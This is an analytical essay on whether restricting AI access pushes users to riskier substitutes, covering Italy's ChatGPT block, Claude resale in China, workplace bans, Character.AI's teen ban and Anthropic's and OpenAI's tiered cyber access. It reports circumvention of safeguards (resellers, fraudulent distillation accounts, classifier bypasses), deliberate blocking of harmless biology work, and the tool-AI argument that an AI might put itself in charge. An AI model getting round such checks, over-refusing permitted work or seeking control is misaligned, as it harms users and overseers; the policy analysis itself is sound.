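Access over the internet avoids some of this, because a supplier can end the service, as the United States could have stopped sending fuel to Taiwan. O'Keefe also proposes testing models for dangerous capabilities before release and exempting those that have none from the agreement. For the rest, the supplier would have to check both where the model was and how people used it. O'Keefe accepts that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and that nobody yet knows how to verify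 such an agreement at an acceptable cost.

The threat to cut off a member also weakens if that member can buy elsewhere. US companies had won only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017, and Miller accepts that this reduced US influence. AI suppliers face competition too, especially from Chinese open-weight models. In May 2025 the US government withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to US chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) urged the government to keep some form of tier system, use chips as leverage and do more against smuggling to China. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would promote technology sharing, according to the National Institute for Public Policy.

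O'Keefe thinks the plan would probably work best if private companies did most frontier development and governments regulated them in good faith. It may be harder to get governments to limit systems they build for themselves.

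## What people do when an AI service is closed to them

An exchange like Chips for Peace would work only if suppliers could cut off a country that broke the rules. Governments, AI companies and employers have already closed AI services to large groups of people, and some researchers have tried to measure what those people did next. Most of the evidence is about whether people kept using AI, with very little about harm.

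### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block to study programmers, because GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, keeps a public, timestamped record of their work.

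Within three weeks of the block, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian developers had fallen by around 50% for two working days. There is little evidence for this figure, though people still quote it. "Output" here meant releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for others to install. Only 2.4% of the users in the main group published one on an average day, and the block lowered that by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. With the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from about 9% to 91%.

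Three broader measures of activity, including one that counted code submissions, did not change significantly. Users who listed no employer or other organisation showed no significant change on any measure. By the third working day, the effect on releases had disappeared.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that version with a larger study.

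| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Main measure | Publishing a release | Any of several productive actions, such as submitting code |
| Main result | A fall of about half for two working days | No significant change overall |

The new measure covers ordinary work, which about 23% of users did on a given day. Experienced developers showed no systematic fall in output. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes these developers proposed. The effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on ChatGPT answers they could not recognise as wrong, though they allow that ChatGPT may simply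 have been a distraction. They counted anyone who had opened a GitHub account since 2017 as less experienced, so some of these beginners may have been experienced developers with new accounts.

The block did make Italian users about a third less likely to close an "issue", which is a bug report or a request for a change. But the earlier figure isn't good evidence that bans halve productivity, because its authors no longer stand behind it.

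Both versions report a jump in Italian interest in tools for getting round internet blocks. The evidence, which the 2024 version calls tentative, comes from search trends and national usage data. These can't show who used the tools or whether they reached ChatGPT, so the share of Italian users who got round the block is unknown.

Many programmers may not have needed the product Italy closed, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, was a close substitute and stayed on sale throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Claude and Google's Bard as alternatives, but few Italians could have used either that month. The study can't distinguish people who switched to another AI tool from people who did without one.

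### ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI does not offer it

OpenAI does not allow people in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries to use ChatGPT. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tried to find out how many scientists there used it anyway. They couldn't see OpenAI's records, so they looked for traces of ChatGPT use in preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before peer review.

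Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao and colleagues took thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish each one, and trained a program to tell the two versions apart. They then ran it on about 340,000 preprints posted between 2019 and early 2024. The program wrongly flagged 2% to 4.5% of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, depending on the field and the country. But these false alarms were no more common in restricted countries, and the program did better than two commercial detectors.

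By August 2023 the program detected ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints. The figure was 11.1% in countries with legal access and 22.3% in China. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese rival, opened to the general public only at the end of that month, so it can't explain much of the gap.

This is good evidence that the restriction failed to keep ChatGPT away from Chinese scientists. It is much weaker evidence on how far the restriction reduced their use, because we don't know how many would have used ChatGPT if OpenAI had let them. If a restriction ends a share c of use, and the remaining use is 22.3%, unrestricted use would have been

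22.3% / (1 − c)

With c = 0.5, that comes to about 45%. A figure well above the 11.1% in countries with legal access is quite possible, because scientists who have to publish in a foreign language have an unusually strong reason to want a program that polishes their English.

Bao and colleagues tested this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 percentage points higher where ChatGPT was restricted. That makes a very large hidden effect less likely. But more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the test mostly compares China with its neighbours. It can't separate the effect of OpenAI's restriction from other differences in Chinese science.

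ChatGPT had no major public rival in the first ten weeks after its release, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in use between restricted and unrestricted countries during that time. The estimated difference was almost exactly zero in biology and medicine. In the other fields, including physics and computer science, estimated use was 2.1 points lower where ChatGPT was restricted, with a margin of error from 4.6 points lower to slightly higher. Use was still low everywhere, so a two-point drop could have been a large share of it. The restriction may have reduced use in some fields for a few weeks, until people found a way round it.

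Bao and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. Scientists with legal access may use ChatGPT mainly for programming or reading, which leaves no trace in an abstract. Some of the later preprints may show the influence of other models. Scientists may also be more eager and better equipped to get around a restriction than most people are.

### Claude in China

The preprint mostly covers a period when Chinese users had no good legal alternative. They have since gained several. DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, publish some of the most capable open-weight models in the world, and anyone in China may use them.

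Anthropic has never offered Claude in mainland China. In September 2025 it also barred companies in other countries if Chinese firms owned more than half of them. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from restricted regions had kept getting access. An executive expected the rule to cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

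Chinese programmers kept buying Claude from resellers. Academics and engineers at several technology companies in China told WIRED they preferred it to Chinese models for writing code (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, June 2026). Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who has studied the resale market, put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones and said the gap was obvious in programming. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, described reports that two large companies, Ant Group and ByteDance, had also found ways to use Claude. By October the resale market had expanded rapidly, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026).

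A legal alternative therefore did not absorb all the demand. It is hard to tell how much it did absorb, because reporters looking for Claude users will miss programmers who tried DeepSeek and were satisfied. Yuan (2026), in *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of Claude account bans, sees little reason to use Claude just for chat and thinks its irreplaceable attraction is programming and agents. If that is right, domestic models have met most of the everyday demand but not the demand for the most advanced abilities. A regulator would prefer the reverse, since the most advanced abilities are the most likely to be dangerous.

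Nobody has published a reliable figure for the size of the resale market. In a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it had found breaking its rules, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue. Yuan thinks Chinese users contributed a considerable part of it. But the estimate doesn't measure the resale market, because it covers every kind of violation in every country and leaves out rule-breakers Anthropic didn't detect.

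Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That was nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The total covers all violations, with no breakdown by region, and can include several accounts from one determined person. The increase could mean more evasion or better detection.

The restrictions inconvenience people. Anthropic began asking some customers for identity documents in April 2026. In *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, Osawa described the co-founder of a Beijing start-up who lost access to Claude Code that week but could not tell whether the new checks were the reason. Users who lose an account have to pay for another or switch to something else. Some presumably give up, though none of the published figures show how many.

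Some of the demand comes from rival developers who want to copy a product's abilities, and a restricted version without those abilities would be no use to them. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says the companies used Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called *distillation*.

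Chinese open-weight models are legal alternatives, but they are not safer substitutes, since nobody monitors a downloaded copy. Resale also weakens monitoring, because Anthropic sees the reseller's account and not the person typing. A restriction that moves users to either could therefore raise h′. In a 2025 interview that Yuan recounts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the company could sell China access for work such as drug development and refuse military uses. Anthropic has not done so, so it is unknown whether a restricted but legal Claude would have drawn customers away from the resellers.

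Buyers may also switch because they fear losing access later. When Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model worldwide in June 2026, Z.ai advertised its own model as one that nobody could withdraw, and its shares rose by over 30% in a day, according to Fortune (2026).

### Unapproved AI at work

Employers can restrict AI more easily than a country can, because they control the computers and can dismiss people who break the rules. Many workers still use forbidden tools. Gartner, a research and consulting company, surveyed 302 heads of cybersecurity in the spring of 2025 and found that 69% of their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

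That figure says little about how many employees do it. Suppose only one worker in 500 breaks the rule. In a company of 1,000 people, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

so nearly every large company could truthfully report a violation even if almost everyone obeyed. The survey also combined evidence with suspicion.

Surveys of workers give a closer estimate of the amount of use. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive company information into a public chatbot. An earlier survey by Salesforce, which sells AI to businesses, found that more than half of those using generative AI at work had used tools their employer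 had not approved. Neither result shows that half of workers defy a ban, because some employers had no AI policy and a worker can break a policy with an approved tool, for example by giving it a client's private data.

The obvious remedy is to supply an approved tool. Gomes would expect this to help, having warned that restrictions without alternatives push people to unapproved tools. The closest thing to before-and-after data comes from a January 2026 report by Netskope, which sells software for monitoring office networks. The report covers generative AI use at its customers' workplaces.

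| Share of people using generative AI at work | A year earlier | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Used a personal account | 78% | 47% |
| Used an account managed by the employer | 25% | 62% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some people used both. Risky use grew even though its share fell, because Netskope also reported that the number of people using these tools had roughly tripled. Approved accounts seem to have replaced a good deal of unapproved use, but if 100 people used generative AI at a typical company in the first year and 300 in the second, the number with personal accounts rose from 78 to 141.

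It might have grown even more without the approved accounts. Netskope's data can't show whether it would have, because companies that bought approved tools often blocked personal accounts or trained their staff at the same time. Netskope's customers have also paid for monitoring, so they are probably stricter than most employers.

Approval also creates new use. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers. They reported in 2025 that 83% of workers had used AI chatbots for work where the employer encouraged it, compared with 47% where the employer did not. Employers may encourage AI where staff already want it, so encouragement may not have caused the whole difference. If it did, then of every 83 users at an encouraging employer, 36 would not otherwise have used a chatbot.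 Even if the approved tool replaced a riskier one for all of the other 47, the replacement share d would be

47 / 83 ≈ 0.57

counting people instead of uses. An approved tool that is a tenth as risky as a public chatbot would still reduce harm easily. One that is 60% as risky would not.

### The US military's own chatbots

The US armed forces have tried both a ban and a substitute. In September 2023 the Space Force told its staff to stop using web-based generative AI on government data. In June 2024 the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, released NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on the military's unclassified network. Staff could use it to summarise documents, draft text and write code without sending anything to an outside company. About 80,000 people tried it within several months.

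NIPRGPT's popularity does not show what it replaced. Some of those 80,000 people would otherwise have pasted their work into ChatGPT, while others had obeyed the rules and never used a chatbot at work. The Air Force has not published figures on visits to public chatbots before and after the release, so there is no way to estimate d.

The release of NIPRGPT, an approved tool, did not end unapproved use across the Pentagon. In January 2025, about seven months later, Bloomberg reported that Defense Department employees had used their work computers to reach DeepSeek's chatbot on servers in China for at least two days before the department cut off access. DeepSeek had just become famous, so many may only have been curious. The report did not show whether the same people had access to NIPRGPT or had found it inadequate.

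NIPRGPT closed at the end of 2025. By then the Pentagon had opened GenAI.mil, a site for all of its roughly three million military and civilian staff and contractors. The site began with a version of Google's Gemini and later added other companies' models. It had more than a million users within about two months. GenAI.mil gave employees the kind of commercial models they might have sought elsewhere, inside a system the department controls, so it should be a much closer substitute than an experimental chatbot. However, the user count again includes many people who had never used a forbidden tool.

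No published study appears to isolate the effect of an approved chatbot on unapproved use. The Pentagon may already have the data for such a study. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its own network over data security concerns, while the Air Force kept it. Network records should show whether Army staff then turned to public chatbots more than Air Force staff did.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

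Character.AI ran a popular service where people talked with AI characters, many of them invented by other users. Several families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides or self-harm. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and lowered the limit in steps. To enforce the rule, the company estimated users' ages from their behaviour and asked some for proof of age.

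On the day the ban took full effect, the company launched a replacement called Stories. A teenager chooses characters, a genre and a premise, and the AI writes an illustrated story that sometimes stops to let the reader choose what happens next. This removes most of what worried the families, because a character in a branching story can't easily spend four hours a night persuading a lonely 14-year-old that it loves him.

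Whether Stories meets the same demand depends on what teenagers wanted from the chats. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a US organisation that advises parents on technology, 30% of the teenagers who used AI companions said they did so because it was entertaining, and Stories might suit them. But 12% used companions to say things they would not tell friends or family, which a story with multiple-choice endings does not let them do. They may also be the users the company had most reason to worry about. Patients who kept using street heroin despite methadone treatment responded far better to a close substitute than to a distant one, and these teenagers may too.

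Very little is known about where the teenagers went. Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, told the news site TechCrunch that the company had already lost much of its under-18 audience because of earlier safety measures. He expected to lose more and said it was hard to predict how many teenagers would move to the new features. On the service's Reddit forum, some teenagers were angry, while others were relieved because they thought the ban would help them stop. These few posts don't establish which reaction was more common, and anyone who had already moved to another service had less reason to post there.

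Teenagers who lost Character.AI had plenty of other services to choose from. The Pew Research Center surveyed American teenagers shortly before the announcement and found that 9% used Character.AI, while 59% used ChatGPT. Most of those affected therefore probably knew another chatbot already. Some could have stayed by passing as adults or moved to smaller companion services with weaker safeguards. No public data appear to show how many did any of these things, or how many stopped.

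The missing numbers matter because, as with OxyContin, users who move to something worse can cancel the gain from those who stop. If 40% of the lost conversations moved to other companion services, those services would have to be more than 2.5 times as harmful as Character.AI for the ban to backfire. If 80% moved, the threshold would fall to 1.25 times. The teenagers most attached to their characters are probably the most likely to look for new ones, so the average across all users may understate the risk to the few users the ban was mainly meant to protect.

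## AI products with restrictions that vetted users can have lifted

Character.AI sorted its customers by age, and Anthropic and OpenAI now sort some of theirs by profession. Anyone can buy a version of their best models that gives little help with dangerous work, and people who can show that they do such work legitimately may apply for a version with fewer limits. This is the closest AI has come to a controlled medicine, although the company that makes the product decides who may have it, not an independent doctor.

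### Lending a tool without giving away the design

This idea is called *structured access*, a term from Shevlane's 2022 chapter. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Microsoft's partial release of DialoGPT showed that sharing only part of the file is a poor way to control use. Structured access instead lets people use the tool while the developer keeps the file.

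Shevlane's main early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered over the internet from 2020, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce disinformation. OpenAI approved the developers who built products on GPT-3 and restricted what they could build. It treated extracting keywords from a document as generally safe, banned spam, and judged social media posts case by case. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been approved, while one that talked about anything would not. OpenAI could also relax its own rules, and at the end of 2022 it released an open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

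### One model in two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to organisations that defend important software. The company had kept the model from the public because it was so good at attacking software. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The project started with about 50 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, and SC Media reported that Anthropic announced 150 more around the start of June.

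On 9 June Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing's members. Both use the same underlying model, but they differ in the safeguard classifiers that check what people ask Fable to do. A first check looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity, and a second classifier makes the final decision on anything the first one flags. If the request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Mythos 5 lifts the cybersecurity restrictions for Glasswing's members.

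Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal. It may also mean fewer users switch to another company's model, because a student who gets a slightly worse explanation of cell division has less reason to leave than one who gets no explanation. Anthropic has not published a comparison of how many users leave after an Opus answer and how many leave after a refusal.

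Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. An attacker can split a job into many requests that each look harmless, and staff can find the pattern only if they can review earlier requests. Anthropic promised not to train models on these records and to log every time an employee reads them. The rule still caused problems for firms that had promised their clients not to store data.

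In tests before the launch, outside researchers competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get around the restrictions. They found no *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test period, and Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out.

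### What the 95% figure covers

Anthropic reported at the launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to Opus. In those sessions, customers got essentially the same performance as from Mythos. This is good evidence that a restricted product can satisfy most ordinary demand, since few people who use AI for tasks like repairing a spreadsheet or summarising a contract also need it for hacking.

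It says much less about people who do want the blocked abilities. Suppose security researchers and biologists account for 2% of sessions and every one of those falls back to Opus, along with 2% of everyone else's. The share of sessions with a fallback is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 4%

so Anthropic could truthfully report 96% without a fallback even if Fable had failed every specialist who tried it. Specialists who know about the restrictions may also stop asking. A criminal who slips past the classifiers adds to the 95%, and one who uses a different model does not appear in the figures at all.

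The figure also doesn't measure d, the replacement share. Nobody could buy an unrestricted Mythos in June 2026, so most Fable sessions probably replaced work on an older Claude or a rival's chatbot. The restrictions may have prevented a lot of harm compared with releasing the same model without them, but that wouldn't show that they drew anyone away from a more dangerous product.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

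Anthropic knew that Fable's classifiers would block many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says the company made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests that look harmless. It also weakens jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the classifier usually unlocks only something harmless.

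Suppose users make a million requests about software security, and 100 of them come from attackers. A narrow safety margin blocks 1% of the harmless requests and misses 10 of the attackers', while a wide one blocks 10% and misses one. Widening the margin stops nine more dangerous requests and blocks about 90,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if one of the nine would have helped an attacker shut down a power grid. But some of the 90,000 come from engineers trying to repair the same grid, so the wider margin harms security as well as inconveniencing users.

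Fable 5's restrictions affected biologists most. At launch, the model blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Most of the earlier fallbacks were therefore unnecessary by the company's revised standard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the original broad version, arguing that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

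The remaining blocks are harder to remove. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model after the August update, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier can't easily distinguish such a scientist from a poisoner based on the request alone, which is the reason for checking the person as well.

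### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI's vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, had three levels in May 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with examples.

If an ordinary user asks GPT-5.5 for a demonstration attack on a published software flaw, the model refuses or offers something safer, such as a program that checks whether a system has the flaw. A vetted defender using the same model gets the demonstration and a vulnerable test server to try it on. The model still refuses to run the attack against a live website for that defender. GPT-5.5-Cyber will do so, but OpenAI offers this version only to a smaller group whose work includes authorised break-in tests.

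OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and did not design it to be much more capable. Vetted customers therefore get permission more than extra ability, whereas an unvetted Fable customer with a security question gets a weaker model.

OpenAI checks applicants' identities before lifting restrictions. From June it also required individuals who use the most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, and let organisations confirm that they had equivalent protection. This makes it harder for a criminal who can't pass the vetting to steal the account of someone who did. Vetted defenders still may not use the models to steal passwords, hide inside a network, spread malware or attack other people's systems.

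### Who gets in, and who decides

Anthropic reorganised its own vetting in October 2026. The table summarises the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
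| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Who decides | Anthropic, usually within two days | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |

Individuals have to show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access must confirm that they run background checks and control their staff's devices. They must also supply evidence of their work, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Every tier forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

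These rules leave out some people with good reasons to apply. An independent researcher, however skilled, can get Defense Access but nothing higher. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a recent discovery needs at least a year's registration, two certified testers and a record of past work. These conditions sensibly guard against criminals who set up a company to get access, but they probably also favour established firms. Customers in China and other places where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude can't apply.

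Shevlane anticipates the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He answers that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives them no say over what others do. Only wider governance could give them that say, for example if the state set rules for access, as it does for selling alcohol to minors, or if an independent civil society body set the standards. This is a fair reply to people who would publish everything, but it does not help an applicant whom Anthropic rejects today, since the company reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion".

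Anthropic also lets customers it has not vetted use Mythos indirectly. Since August, businesses with an enterprise subscription have been able to use it through Claude Security, which scans their code, lists the flaws and suggests repairs for a person to approve. These customers never give Mythos instructions directly, so they can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes similar products that other security companies are building.

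Claude Security is very close to the restricted tool for finding software flaws that a bank might want instead of an unrestricted model. Its safety depends on customers scanning only their own code, as Anthropic intends, because a list of unrepaired flaws in someone else's software would help an attacker even without instructions for exploiting them.

### The June suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government in effect banned both the restricted product, Fable 5, and the less restricted one, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity restrictions. On 12 June the Commerce Department responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality at login, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door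 open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes an analyst who said no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

About 100 security professionals published a letter on 15 June asking the government to reverse the order (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). They argued that the order had taken the best models from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Several signatories run or work for security companies, which may want these models. The letter also came too early to include evidence of what defenders had done without the models.

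Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. If so, the order did little to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the government's testers also examined the safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed they were extremely strong.

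The government let a group of US organisations return to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable came back the next day. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Meanwhile, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By the end of the month, the government was relying more on vetting and tighter restrictions than on a ban.

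### Where Fable's users went

The best available data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned study of its traffic, reports that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the launch to 17.6% two weeks later. Over the same period, Z.ai's share rose from nothing to 6.7%, with its open-weight model GLM-5.2 coming out within days of the suspension. The study concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

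The picture looks different when the shares are converted into trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one).

| Week in June 2026 | All models | Anthropic | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable | 24 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 9–15, Fable on sale for three days | 29 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 16–22, Fable suspended | 32 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| 23–29, Fable suspended | 32 | 5.6 | 2.1 |

Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by only about 0.4 trillion tokens after the launch week, while Z.ai's rose by 2.1 trillion. Most of Z.ai's growth therefore matches no net loss at Anthropic, which was still handling more traffic than before Fable came out. (The zeros also seem to leave out an older GLM model, which had nearly 2% of traffic according to the study's own daily figures.)

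Many Fable users probably went back to Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale and was the closest replacement. On a test of long office tasks reported by Tom's Hardware, Fable scored 1,587, Opus 1,356 and GLM-5.2 1,266. If these ratings work as they do in chess, Opus would beat GLM about 63% of the time. Fable had also been available for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it.

Some of GLM's growth would have happened without the suspension, because the model was new and cost about a tenth as much as Fable. Gordon reports that the four most popular models on OpenRouter were already Chinese before GLM-5.2 appeared. OpenRouter's figures also exclude everyone who buys directly from Anthropic, and they don't show whether the same developers switched models.

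The figures also can't show where people went for security work, which matters more for harm than the total. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that in a test by the security firm Semgrep, GLM-5.2 detected flaws better than Anthropic's Claude Code, so defenders and attackers both had a capable alternative that nobody monitors once they have downloaded it. But Fable had already blocked most security work, so Glasswing's members lost the most. Japan, which had been given access to Mythos through Glasswing, suggested that it might turn to another restricted service, from OpenAI, for help with its defences.

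Some customers may have left because they no longer trusted Fable to stay available. In July the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty over access to Fable. By then the uncertainty was about whether Anthropic would keep Fable in its subscription plans, so his remark is weak evidence about the effect of the government's order.

### The November versions

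Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again as one model with two sets of restrictions. It also invites biomedical researchers to apply for Mythos through a separate vetting programme (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable now sends blocked security questions to Opus 4.8 and biology questions to the newer Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, some customers may avoid the 30-day storage rule, and the company is developing a system that would keep the records on the customer's own servers.

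Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks can't confirm that, because a more lenient classifier would also block less. The filters still make mistakes, and Anthropic warns even vetted users that the filters may block security work the programme allows.

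Vetted users gain an advantage in finding software flaws. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 known flaws its models could rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, so it missed a little over half as many. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its results compared with the previous version. Defenders who can't get through the vetting therefore have a reason to look for another powerful model.

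### Whether outsiders can check the vetting

Outsiders have tested the classifiers far more than the process for vetting users. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department have tried to get past Fable's restrictions, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many people apply for vetted access, how many it rejects, or how often approved users break the rules. The US government takes part in decisions on Anthropic's highest tier. This provides some outside scrutiny, though the government also has its own interest in who can attack a power grid.

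Small errors in vetting could matter a great deal. If one approved user in 1,000 were malicious, a programme with 20,000 users would contain about 20 of them, each with a stronger tool than the public can buy. An auditor could test the vetting by submitting false applications, much as inspectors send teenagers to buy alcohol. The auditor could also review a sample of rejected applications to see how many honest defenders the rules exclude, and compare approved users' stated purposes with their stored requests. Where records are kept for only 30 days, that comparison would have to be continuous or very quick.

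Shevlane suggested going further by having a central body host models from many developers and decide who gets access, applying one standard to all the models. This body would have less reason than a developer to approve a doubtful applicant for the sake of a sale. But it would also hold many dangerous models in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves.

No published data appear to show that vetted access has reduced the use of unrestricted models. Anthropic's October expansion could provide some. Researchers could ask applicants which models they had used for the blocked work before applying, then ask both approved and rejected applicants again six months later. If rejected applicants kept using unmonitored open-weight models and approved ones largely stopped, that would be evidence that vetted access replaces those models. The two groups would differ in other ways, so it would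 be most useful to compare applicants who barely passed with those who barely failed. Criminals would not answer truthfully, if they answered at all, so even a good survey would mostly measure the effect on defenders.

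## Whether restricted AI is useful enough to compete

A restricted product can draw people away from a riskier one only if it does most of what they want at a price they will pay. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the subjects their models help with. An older proposal, tool AI, would prevent the AI from acting at all. People have argued since 2012 about whether an AI that only advises could compete with one that does the work itself.

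### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in May 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he agreed that an AGI acting as an agent would be dangerous, but thought nobody needed to build one. In a passage quoted in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he reasoned that both kinds of program begin by calculating which action would best achieve some goal. A tool then explains the result, while an agent carries out the action. In most software the two steps are separate, so programmers can choose how the second one works. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and displays the best, and it has no reason to trick a driver who prefers another.

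Yudkowsky replied a month later that tool AI would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent, and that few leading thinkers on AGI were proposing it. Others argued that a summary of a plan might leave out the drawback people would care about most. Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, added that a tool is the cleverest resource its owner has, so the best plan it can find may well be to put itself in charge.

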